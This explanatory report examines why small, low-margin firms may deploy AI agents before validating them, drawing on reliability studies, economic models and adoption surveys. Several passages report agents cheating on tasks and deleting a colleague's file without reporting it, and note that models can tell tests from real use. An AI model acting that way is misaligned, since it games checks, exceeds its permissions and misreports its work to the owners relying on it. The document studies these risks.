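# Competitive pressure to deploy immature AI agents in fragmented low-margin industries

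## Thin-margin industries of small firms and the agents they are offered

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as making calls, sending messages or changing records, as well as answer questions. An agent is immature when its error rate in the buyer's own work is unknown or too high for the task. Competitive pressure is the loss a firm expects if its rivals adopt a technology and it does not. A plumber who fears losing customers to a rival whose agent answers the phone may install one too, before anyone knows how often it books the wrong day or quotes the wrong price.

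That could happen in any business, but it matters most in industries of small, low-margin firms, because these firms usually employ nobody who can test software and have little money to cover mistakes.

### Many firms, little profit

In a fragmented industry, many small firms share the market and none can set prices. Economists often measure fragmentation with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and 10 for a thousand equal firms.

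Most US firms are small. The *United States 2025 State Profile* (2025), from the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, reports that in 2022 about 5.7 million firms had one to 19 employees and about 650,000 had 20 to 499. A further 29.8 million businesses have no employees. Trucking is an extreme example. More than 90% of carriers, the firms that haul freight in their own trucks, operate ten trucks or fewer, according to the financial-data company PitchBook (2026).

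Firms in a fragmented industry can still be profitable, so the relevant measure here is profit margin, the share of revenue a firm keeps after its costs. The American Transportation Research Institute, or ATRI (2026), publishes average operating margins for US carriers, which measure what remains after running costs. The last column below applies each 2025 margin to a load that pays $2,000, an illustrative figure.

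| Type of carrier | Average operating margin, 2025 | Kept from a $2,000 load |
|---|---|---|
| Tank (liquids) | 4.0% | $80 |
| Truckload (one customer fills the truck) | below 1.0% | under $20 |
| Refrigerated | below 1.0% | under $20 |
| Flatbed | −0.5% | a loss of $10 |

By these figures, a truckload carrier that quotes one job $100 too low loses at least as much as it earns on five others. Only two groups, neither much like the typical carrier, had healthy margins in ATRI's data: carriers that combine many customers' small shipments in one truck, and fleets of more than 1,000 trucks.

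Restaurants, building contractors and home-care agencies are generally small firms with thin margins, though for different reasons. Restaurants are cheap to open, and diners can easily go elsewhere. Contractors bid against each other for one job at a time. In home care a public payer often fixes the price, so an agency that wants more profit has to cut its costs. All three depend heavily on the telephone and on paperwork that the owner does in the evening, and vendors now offer AI agents to do this work.

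### What the agent does, and who sells it

When a customer calls a heating contractor at nine in the evening about a broken boiler, an AI agent can book an appointment, whereas a chatbot would only give the opening hours. The agent converts the speech to text, and its underlying model selects each next step: getting the address, looking up the customer, checking the calendar, adding the appointment and sending a confirmation. The same agent may also draft quotes from a price list or call customers whose invoices are overdue.

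Each extra step in a call gives an agent another chance to make a mistake. If it gets each of five steps right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole call right only about 90% of the time.

*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) sorts tasks for AI agents by how well they suit small and medium-sized companies. Good candidates are frequent, digital, easy to verify and limited in the harm they can do, such as sorting requests, extracting invoice data and preparing a draft offer. Legal commitments and large payments without human approval are poor starting points. This is a position paper with no field study behind it, but the distinction is useful. Drafting a quote for the owner to check is a suitable task, while telling a caller the price comes close to making a commitment.

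Koch and Wellbrock also describe a scale of autonomy. At level 1, the software only answers or drafts. At level 3, it uses tools and a person approves what it does. At level 4, it handles standard cases alone and passes on the rest, and at level 5 it runs with minimal human involvement. They recommend levels 2 to 4 for smaller companies, and level 4 only once the firm has stable measurements and controls. An after-hours phone agent fits this advice badly because the contractor buys it for hours when nobody is awake to approve anything, so it works at level 4 from the first night.

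Few small firms build their own AI agents. Large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge for use of their models, and software vendors build agents on top of these models and rent them out, often under names like "AI receptionist". Somebody then has to connect the agent to the phone line, calendar and customer records, load the price list, write instructions in ordinary English and decide what the agent may do without asking. Koch and Wellbrock call a person who can do this well an integrator, and think such people are scarcer than good models. In a six-person firm, the integrator is the owner or the vendor's help desk. The firm then relies on an outside supplier for a tool it cannot inspect, repair or quickly replace, which is known as vendor dependence.

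Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that an agent should be tested as a particular firm has deployed it, including the model version, connected tools, access rights and operating environment. They wrote for banks, but the argument doesn't depend on banking. An agent that can only read a calendar carries a different risk from the same product with permission to issue refunds. A vendor's demonstration is evidence about the vendor's configuration, which may differ from the buyer's.

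### Why a high average score does not settle reliability

Reliability is how consistently an agent does a task correctly across repeated tries and changed conditions. The usual test result, an average score from one try at each task, leaves most of that out. An agent that scores 90% might fail on the same tenth of tasks every time, in which case the owner can avoid giving it those tasks. Or it might fail on a random tenth each time, which is much harder to manage.

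*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts, with twelve measures in total.

Consistency measures how similar an agent's outcomes are across repeated runs of the same task. If the agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of the runs, its outcome score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². It scores 1 if it succeeds in every run, 0.36 if it succeeds in four out of five, and 0 if it succeeds in half. An agent that fails every run also scores 1, so the score is of little use without the agent's accuracy.

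Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. To change the conditions, the researchers broke the agent's tools, renamed data fields and reworded the instructions. An agent whose accuracy falls from 90% to 72% when customers phrase things differently scores 0.8.

Predictability concerns the agent's stated confidence. The main measure is 1 minus the average squared gap between that confidence and the actual outcome across tasks. The squared gap reaches its maximum of 1 when the agent is certain and wrong.

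Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, as 1 minus the product of the chance that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity when it does. They keep safety out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous in the other 1% would still score well on average.

The study ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. Accuracy rose a lot over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little. Of the two task sets, the more relevant to a small firm is a simulated customer-service desk, where agents change bookings, process cancellations and issue refunds. Reliability improved moderately there, and newer models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation in every model. Many models also remained sensitive to rewording, which is a problem for software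 that talks to the public. However, the customer-service set had only 26 tasks, and developers have since released stronger models.

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), reports results for newer models. The researchers wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people can answer, such as counting the mugs in a picture, and put each question to 18 models six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The top five averaged 86%.

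The gap between those figures is smaller than it would be if a model's errors fell at random, because the errors cluster. With random errors, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. Averaged across models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

These figures do not predict errors on a contractor's phone line, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly, the models had no tools, and 73% of wrong answers involved misreading an image. But small differences in accuracy would also grow quickly for the contractor. On the test, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every answer had to be right. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the core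 questions correctly, which is below the best models' score on a single try.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how an agent reaches its result. Gray Swan, a security startup, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. An agent cheats when it takes a shortcut that fools the scoring or defeats the purpose of the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent told to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. In a small firm, an agent might similarly clear overdue invoices by marking them paid.

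The table shows how five models did on both tests. The first two columns of figures come from Kelly and colleagues. The cheating rates come from Gray Swan, as reported by Faisal in the case of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Right on one try | All 16 answers right | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 8.0% |
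| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon are nearly level on both accuracy columns, yet Neon cheated about seven times as often. Knowing the developer helps little, since Google made both the model at 8.0% and the one at 62.8%. A restaurant owner who rents an "AI receptionist" may not know which model it uses, and the vendor can switch to a cheaper one without the owner noticing. Gray Swan's scenarios are not restaurant bookings, so 62.8% is not a forecast of how a receptionist would behave, but the differences between models are large and the buyer cannot see them from the product.

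### How many trials a buyer would need

The remedy is validation, which means testing an agent on the firm's own tasks, before and during use, to estimate how often and how badly it fails.

Let *p* be the agent's true error rate. If trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence, a clean run rules out any error rate that would produce such a run 5% of the time or less. Thirty clean trials therefore rule out only error rates above about 9.5%, which just excludes an agent that gets one call in ten wrong. An agent that gets one call in twenty wrong would pass about 21% of the time, and one that gets one call in fifty wrong would pass more than half the time.

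To show that the error rate is below 1%, the firm needs 299 trials with no errors. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives the approximate upper limit on the rate. If one error occurs, the firm needs 473 trials.

A contractor who takes 20 calls a day needs 15 working days to collect 300 trials, and a person who spends five minutes checking each one needs 25 hours. Thirty trials take a day and a half, and would probably seem like enough to the contractor.

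Even 300 trials may prove less than the formula implies, because it assumes that the test calls resemble real ones and that the agent stays the same. Kelly and colleagues found that errors cluster on particular questions, so calling the agent 300 times with the same request about a boiler reveals almost nothing about how it handles a landlord with three addresses. Hsu and colleagues point out that a model update, a new tool or wider access rights can void earlier results, and a small firm may never learn that its vendor has changed the model.

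Some tasks don't need an error rate below 1%. An owner could sensibly accept a fairly high rate from an agent that only takes messages after hours, because the alternative is voicemail. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction: an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works unattended. The owner of an immature agent cannot tell which kind of job it is fit for.

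### Two kinds of margin

A safety margin is the slack between normal operation and harm, such as spare time, checks, backups and human review. It is separate from profit margin, and a firm can have one without the other. For example, a profitable clinic may have no backup for its records, while a struggling carrier may still pay a dispatcher to read every address back to the driver.

Thin margins leave carriers little money for spare staff time. The dispatcher's wages come out of the $20 that a truckload carrier keeps from a load, and so would the cost of 25 hours spent checking an agent's calls. ATRI reports that carriers cut their non-driver staff by 7.8% while their trucks got older and ran more miles. Those office workers might have checked an agent's work. The figure shows that carriers look for savings in office staff when profit is this thin, but it does not show that any carrier dropped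 a check it needed.

An agent can add to a firm's safety margin, for instance by answering calls that would otherwise go to voicemail. It can also use up that margin if the firm installs it untested and dismisses the person who would have caught its errors. The question is whether pressure on profit margins leads small firms to give up safety margins, and whether AI agents make this easier to do and harder to notice.

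## Why a small firm might deploy before checking: the economic arguments

Long before AI agents existed, economists writing about farmers, used cars and industrial accidents explained why a firm might adopt a technology it has not checked. In each of their arguments, the owner acts sensibly on limited money and information. Such an owner may still end up relying on an agent that nobody has tested.

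### The treadmill

Willard Cochrane, an agricultural economist, described farming as a treadmill in *Farm Prices: Myth and Reality* (1958). A farmer who adopts a cheaper method early earns more at first, because costs fall before the price does. As other farmers follow, total output rises and the price falls. Eventually the adopters earn about what they did at the start, while the farmers who held out sell at a loss and must adopt or quit.

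The same argument applies to a freight broker, a firm that finds a truck for a customer's load and keeps part of what the customer pays. Suppose every broker keeps $100 a load and spends $98 on staff and overheads, so it earns $2. An agent that books trucks cuts the cost to $92, and the first broker to use it earns $8 a load. Once most brokers have it, they undercut each other until the fee falls to $94, and the adopters earn $2 again. A broker without the agent now loses $4 on every load. Late adopters adopt only to avoid that loss, since they end up earning the same $2 as before.

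The argument depends on a fragmented industry, customers who see no difference between its firms, and demand that grows more slowly than supply. Farming came close to meeting these conditions. *Farmers as Price Takers* (Fulton, 2005) attributes the long fall in farm prices to supply that outgrew demand as yields rose and farmers cut costs, and adds that low-cost producers can still make a profit. The American totals in *American Agriculture in the Twentieth Century* (Gardner, 2006) support this. Output rose sevenfold with a third of the labor, and real prices for farm products fell by half. The number of farms fell, but those that remained in 2000 were far richer than farms in the sector's so-called golden age. So the treadmill did not keep every farmer poor, though that comparison leaves out the families who left farming. The assumptions also fit a heating contractor with loyal customers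 less well than a freight broker.

Cochrane's farmers adopted methods that did cut costs, whereas an immature agent may only seem to. If its mistakes cost the broker $7 a load in claims that arrive six months later, each adopter is actually spending $99 to earn $94. Until the claims arrive, the fee stays at $94, and even a broker who tested the agent and rejected it would lose money. The treadmill explains why a firm must match its rivals' prices, but not why so many rivals would believe that an untested agent cuts costs.

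### Copying what other firms do

An owner who cannot test an agent can still look at what other owners have bought. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how relying on others' choices can mislead a whole population even when everyone reasons correctly. An informational cascade begins when someone does best by copying earlier choices, regardless of their own information.

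In their simplest model, applied here to contractors, owners decide one after another whether to adopt an agent that has an even chance of being worth having. Each owner has a private hint, such as a trial call to the vendor's demonstration line, that is right with probability *p*, where *p* is greater than one half. Owners see what earlier owners chose, but not their hints or results.

The first owner follows their own hint. If the first adopts, the second also adopts after a good hint but tosses a coin after a bad one, because the two hints cancel out. If both adopt, the third owner knows that the first hint was good and the second probably was, so the third adopts even after a bad hint. The fourth owner learns nothing new from that choice, so the fourth is in the same position and also adopts, as does everyone after. Two early rejections start a cascade of rejection in the same way.

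If each owner's private hint is right with probability *p*, the chance that a long line of owners ends up in the correct cascade is *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]. The industry settles on the wrong choice about 37% of the time when hints are right 60% of the time, and about 19% of the time when they are right 75% of the time. If a thousand owners pooled hints with 75% accuracy, they would almost never make a mistake. At that accuracy, the third owner is already in a cascade about four times in five.

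The cost of testing makes the problem worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect people who must pay for information to stop buying it once a cascade starts. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of this research, also reports that costly private information encourages copying.

One case in the 1992 paper resembles the adoption of an immature product. In a New Mexico village of 84 growers, a new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share of growers planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3% because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. Similarly, a business owner sees at once that an AI agent answers every call, but learns only later what it told the callers. The growers may have just tried the corn and disliked it, so the case illustrates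 a cascade but does not prove that one occurred.

A cascade breaks easily because it rests on two or three early decisions. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of making a few hints public. With a thousand people and hints that are right 75% of the time, one public hint on average raises the chance of ending in the correct cascade from 81% to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. If this carries over to AI agents, a handful of credible public records of how agents fail could change the behavior of many firms that will never test one themselves.

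The model leaves out that owners in a trade talk to each other and that, because they compete, one owner's choice affects another's profit. Honest talk about results would stop a wrong cascade. Adding the treadmill would strengthen a cascade of adoption, because holding out becomes more expensive with each rival that adopts.

### Buying what the firm cannot inspect

The owner's private hint is weak partly because the vendor knows more than the buyer. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) analyzes how this can affect a market, using the example of used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car that looks like a good one.

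Suppose car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot see quality, so all cars sell at one price, say 1. Only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, which is less than the price. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better remaining cars then withdraw them. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of the price to a buyer, so nobody trades.

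For agents, worse products are a likelier result than an empty market. A vendor who has tested a phone agent on thousands of real calls must charge more than one who has not. If contractors cannot tell the two apart, they will pay only for average quality, and the careful vendor loses either sales or the money spent on testing. Akerlof lists institutions that counter this, including guarantees, brand names, chains and licensing. He also notes that a merchant who can recognize quality can profit from the gap between the buyer's and the seller's valuations. The integrators whom Koch and Wellbrock describe could earn a living that way.

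Akerlof assumes that the seller knows the product's quality. A vendor of AI agents often doesn't, because an agent's error rate depends on the buyer's price list, calendar and callers. When buyer and seller know equally little, the used cars in Akerlof's model still sell, at a price that reflects their expected quality. A market for agents would function under the same conditions, but firms would be buying agents of unknown reliability.

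Using a product does not always reveal its quality either. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, distinguishes goods that buyers can judge by looking, such as clothes, from goods they can judge only by consuming, such as wine. Buyers may be unable to judge a credence good even after consuming it. The standard example is car repair, where the customer can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed a new part. Some of an AI receptionist's errors become obvious in use, such as a double booking that leaves two customers expecting the same plumber. But it is also partly a credence good, because when a caller hears the wrong price and hangs up without complaining, the owner never learns that a sale was lost.

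*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways a seller can exploit a buyer who knows less about the product. The seller can supply less than the buyer needs, supply more than the buyer needs, or charge for something better than it delivers. A vendor of AI agents could do all three. For example, it could overcharge by running the service on a cheaper model than the one in the contract. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's relative. Doctors may differ from their patients in other ways, but one would expect this gap if sellers sell less to buyers who understand the product.

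Dulleck and Kerschbamer argue that competition can still keep sellers honest if customers are alike, it is costly to get a diagnosis from one seller and the treatment from another, and customers can either verify what the seller supplied or have a legal claim if it was inadequate. Small firms differ widely in what they need from an agent, and they usually can't verify which model they are renting. Much therefore depends on whether the contract makes the vendor pay for failures.

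### What a test costs per load

An owner who distrusts the vendor can test the agent, but testing costs a small firm about as much as a large one. Showing that an error rate is below 1% takes about 300 error-free trials whether a broker handles 2,000 loads a year or 200,000. If a full validation costs $20,000, for example, that comes to $10 a load over a year for the smaller broker and 10 cents for the larger one.

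If the agent makes a $300 mistake on one load in a hundred, and validation would prevent all of these mistakes, the expected loss without validation is $3 a load, or $6,000 a year for the small broker and $600,000 for the large one. The large broker should test, but the small broker saves $14,000 in the first year by not testing. The test would pay for itself if the result stayed valid for four years, but a model update can invalidate the result long before that.

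Together, a hundred such small brokers would lose $600,000 a year. One shared test might prevent most of that loss, but no single broker has a reason to pay for it.

### Two firms and a choice

Competition also makes delay costly, because a rival may take customers while the firm is still checking. In the following game, also illustrative, two identical firms each choose whether to check their agent first or deploy it now. The figures are one firm's profit for the year, in thousands of dollars.

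| The firm's choice | If the rival checks first | If the rival deploys now |
|---|---|---|
| Check first | 10 | 6 |
| Deploy now | 14 | 8 |
| Deploy now, less 5 for expected failures | 9 | 3 |

In the first two rows, if the rival checks, the firm earns 14 by deploying and 10 by checking. If the rival deploys, the firm earns 8 by deploying and 6 by checking. Deploying earns more in both cases, so it is what game theorists call a dominant strategy. The same reasoning applies to the rival, so both firms deploy and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had checked.

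In the third row, the firm loses 5 to expected failures whenever it deploys unchecked. It then earns more by checking whatever the rival does, 10 rather than 9 if the rival checks and 6 rather than 3 if the rival doesn't. Both firms therefore check and earn 10 each, without a regulator or an agreement between them.

The outcome depends on the expected loss. If it is below 2, each firm does best to deploy whatever its rival does, and if it is above 4, each does best to check. In between, each firm does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one deploys while the other checks. Competitive pressure alone therefore doesn't imply recklessness, but it does when the firm that deploys expects to pay little for failures, either because they are rare and cheap or because someone else pays for them.

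### When the firm cannot pay for the harm

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because that is the most they can lose.

If the expected loss of 5 in the game comes from a 5% yearly chance of a $100,000 claim, a firm with $30,000 in assets expects to lose only 1.5 in the table's units, because it can't lose more than it has. Deploying now earns it 12.5 against a rival that checks and 6.5 against one that deploys, so deploying now is again the dominant strategy. The people whom the agent harms bear the other 3.5. With these figures, firms with less than $40,000 in assets always deploy unchecked, and firms with more than $80,000 always check.

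Shavell's model assumes that care lowers the chance of an accident, that the loss has a fixed size and that victims can do nothing to avoid it. Under these assumptions, firms with few assets both take too little care and take up risky activities too often.

How much care a firm takes depends partly on the liability rule. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes, the poorest firms take no care, and care rises gradually with assets. Under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it was careless, firms start taking full care at a lower level of assets, because careful firms aren't liable. If courts or regulators specified the checks a firm must do before deploying an agent, that might influence small firms that the general threat of a lawsuit does not.

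Insurance, the obvious remedy, has the same flaw. If the owner with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven tenths of the premium pays for losses that the owner would never have borne, so going without can be rational. Compulsory insurance fixes the problem only if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is. Otherwise, a fully insured firm in Shavell's model takes no care. An insurer can verify that a firm owns a safety device more easily than it can verify that the owner of a six-person company reads the agent's call logs. Shavell (2005) instead examines requiring a minimum level of assets, which reduces excessive risk-taking. But such a rule also shuts out firms that could have paid for the losses they would cause on average, as Shavell noted in 1986, and in a fragmented industry that could be a large share of the firms.

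Limited liability weakens a firm's incentive to check for rare, severe failures, because its owners generally don't have to cover losses beyond the firm's assets. A home-care agency whose agent cancels an insulin visit, for example, could face a claim for more than it owns. The incentive to check for common, minor failures stays mostly intact. A plumber whose agent books the wrong day loses a customer and bears the whole cost.

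### How this differs from a race between AI developers

The two-firm game resembles AI companies racing each other at the expense of safety, which economists have modeled in detail. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two developers that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. When the leading developer gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. In equilibrium, both race if that risk is low and hold back if it is high.

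Two large developers can show restraint because a disaster would hurt both of them. When a contractor's agent fails, it harms the contractor and the caller, and a competitor may pick up the business. Two large developers can also watch and respond to each other, which thousands of small firms can't do. An outage or fault at a common vendor would hurt many small firms at once, but one firm's caution does nothing to make it less likely.

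Small firms also have a reason to wait that developers do not. A contractor who waits can rent next year's product, which will have improved without the contractor's help, while a developer that pauses may lose its lead.

### The case for waiting

How much a firm gains by waiting to buy an agent depends on what improves. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, reliability lagged behind accuracy, so a firm that waits can count on a more capable agent but is less sure to get a more reliable one.

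Waiting also lets a firm learn from others' mistakes. Suppose an agent is equally likely to add $6,000 a year to a firm's profit or to cost it $10,000, and the firm can drop it after a year. Adopting now means an expected first-year loss of $2,000. A firm that waits a year and watches its neighbors gets the same information without that expected loss. Waiting is the better choice if the customers lost in that year are worth less than $2,000 and the neighbors' results are visible.

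The treadmill argument was inspired by farmers, but farmers were often slow to adopt new technology. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite interviews with Iowa farmers who took nine years on average between hearing of hybrid corn and planting it. That weakens the idea that thin-margin producers rush into new technology, though the 1992 paper treats the delay as a possible cascade of rejection, in which the same kind of copying that can spread a bad product may have held back a good one.

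Every firm would prefer that another firm go first. The same paper argues that the best-informed person has the least to lose by moving early, which in most trades would mean a larger firm with technical staff. Small firms could then follow a tested example. But if they see only that the large firm uses an agent, and not the checks and restrictions around it, they will buy an agent too and leave out the checks.

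Reputation should reward reliable firms, at least where customers notice the difference. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, set out the theory for airlines, including models in which firms choose extra safety to build a good name. But passengers can't observe safety directly, crashes are too rare to reveal much about one airline, and insurers set premiums mostly by the record of the whole industry. An airline can therefore cut back on safety for a while without anyone noticing. They cite research that found that airlines lose business only temporarily after a crash, and that the loss equals about 15% of one month's revenue. Reputation ought to work much better for a restaurant whose agent loses reservations, because customers find out the same evening.

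Vendors can spread the fixed cost of testing tasks that their customers share. A $20,000 test costs $20 per firm if a thousand firms use the product. But it won't cover each firm's own price list, and the vendor has little reason to pay for it unless buyers can see the result or the vendor has to pay for failures. Testing may also be getting harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Its concern is dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models, but a vendor's test of a phone agent could be misleading for the same reason.

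Finally, the choice between checking and deploying is less stark than in the game. An owner can have the agent draft quotes for a month and approve each one, which tests the agent on the firm's own work while saving some time. This option is least useful for answering after-hours calls.

### What would tell the arguments apart

| Argument | Expected if it holds | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
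| Treadmill | Owners adopt for fear of losing business; prices fall as agents spread | Firms that hold out do as well as adopters |
| Cascade | Owners adopt after seeing others do so, without testing; bad news causes sudden reversals | Owners mostly rely on their own trials |
| Unobservable quality | Reliable and unreliable products sell at similar prices, with few guarantees | Vendors publish error rates and pay for mistakes |
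| Fixed cost | Larger firms validate more, even when they use the same product | Small firms check as thoroughly as large ones |
| Limited liability | Firms with fewer assets check less, especially where one failure could exceed their assets | Care does not vary with assets |
| Waiting | Small firms adopt late, begin with tasks that are easy to undo and drop agents that fail | Small firms give agents unsupervised work early and keep them despite errors |

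Some findings would fit several rows. Small firms might adopt late because they are prudent, because they can't afford the product or because nobody has offered it to them. If small firms don't test, that would fit both the fixed-cost and the limited-liability arguments, and telling them apart would require comparing firms of the same size but different wealth.

Showing that competition causes small firms to skip testing is harder than showing that they skip it, since a small firm with no rivals might not test either. Good evidence would have to show that similar firms check less when they face more competition or earn thinner profit margins.

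## Surveys: how many small firms use agents, why, and what they check

The large surveys of AI use record whether a firm uses AI but not how it chose or tested the software, so they do not allow that comparison. They do show how many small firms have started using AI, which trades are holding back, and what reasons the holdouts give. Most of the polls that ask about choice or testing come from companies and trade groups with an interest in the results.

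### How many firms use AI

The best American figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks the Census Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses with employees, drawn from a sample of 1.2 million. Respondents report, among other things, whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. The sample resembles the population of American firms, so most respondents are small.

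Between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026, 17% to 20% of firms said they used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 37% among firms with 250 or more employees and under 20% among those with four or fewer. Over those months, AI use grew at firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly at smaller ones.

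The share of all US employers using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, and 25.0% in the two weeks to November 1. These figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running record of the survey results kept by the healthcare consultancy Kent Applied. AI use also rose among the smallest firms. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) averaged the six surveys up to October 4 for each size of firm.

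| Employees | Share using AI, average of six surveys to October 4, 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

AI use varies little with size among firms with fewer than 50 employees. Firms with five to nine people, the size of many contractors and restaurants, have the lowest rate, but by less than three points. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, observes that the smallest firms use more AI than their size would predict. This may be partly because young firms tend to be smaller and more inclined to use AI. New consultancies, for example, probably raise the rate among the smallest firms more than family plumbing businesses do.

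AI use varies more by industry than by firm size. In early May, the rate was 19.8% nationally, 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and about 14% in retail. Transportation, construction and agriculture were also near the bottom in the Bureau's data for last winter. Within health care, by Kent Applied's count, nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

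Payment records give a similar ranking without relying on anyone's memory or definition of AI. In *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses*, Wheat, Mac and Passalacqua (2026) followed 4.6 million small firms that bank with Chase. By December 2025, 17.7% of them had paid for an AI service at least once. The share was 39.3% in the information industry, 8.9% in construction and 5.4% in transportation and warehousing. These figures understate use because they leave out free tools and AI features inside other software, but they also count a firm that paid for one month in 2023 and then stopped.

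The payments company Ramp tracks what its business customers buy. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses that data to rank seven industries, and construction comes second to last, above accommodation and food services.

The trades with the thinnest profit margins have generally taken up AI the least. Wheat and colleagues suggest that AI mostly affects knowledge work and does little for physical jobs. That can't be the whole explanation, because roofers also have office work, such as answering calls, writing quotes and chasing overdue invoices, and vendors of AI agents offer to take over those tasks.

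The pattern in Europe is similar. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a paper for the chambers of commerce association Eurochambres, Colajanni (2026) found that small and medium-sized firms trailed larger ones in AI use in every country studied between 2021 and 2025. In the UK, Technopolis and IFF Research surveyed 3,500 businesses for the government in early 2025 and found that 16% used AI, another 5% planned to, and 80% did neither. The 16% figure is low partly because the survey is old.

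### How many of those firms use agents

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) does not count agents separately. Its questionnaire lists "virtual agents" as one of several examples of AI, along with machine learning and voice recognition. A restaurant would therefore answer yes to using AI whether an agent takes its bookings or its owner asks a chatbot to polish the menu.

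The nearest thing to a count comes from the AI supplement, a longer set of AI questions that the Bureau added between November 2025 and February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 117,000 responses, from roughly 10% of the firms approached. Among firms that used AI, 52% used it for sales and marketing, 45% for strategy and business development and 41% for information technology. Distribution, production and purchasing were the least common uses, and 57% of firms used AI in three functions or fewer. Where employees used generative AI, which produces text or images on request, 85% of firms reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for looking things up and 47% for analyzing documents. Nearly all of that is drafting and research for a person to check, the lowest level on Koch and Wellbrock's scale of autonomy.

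Two other answers from the same supplement come closer to measuring delegation, and NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* gives the national figures. Among firms using AI, 10.1% reported that it had performed a task an employee used to do, and 16.1% that it had replaced existing software or equipment. An agent that replaces voicemail would belong in the second group. Since 17.9% of employers used AI at the time, these shares come to about 1.8% and 2.9% of all employers.

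The two figures suggest that at most a few percent of American employers had handed work over to an agent in the winter of 2025–26, though neither is a count of agents. Software that writes advertising copy may replace an employee's task without taking any other action, and an after-hours phone agent may do work that nobody did before. Among firms that did replace employees' tasks, 71% replaced only a small number, according to Bonney and colleagues.

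Wheat and colleagues found that the median small firm paying for AI spent about $30 a month in 2025, down from about $80 in 2022, and that 63% of paying firms spent $40 or less. An entry-level subscription to a general AI service costs $20 to $30. Construction and transportation firms bought these general services and few specialized ones, so the typical contractor who pays for AI appears to have bought a chatbot.

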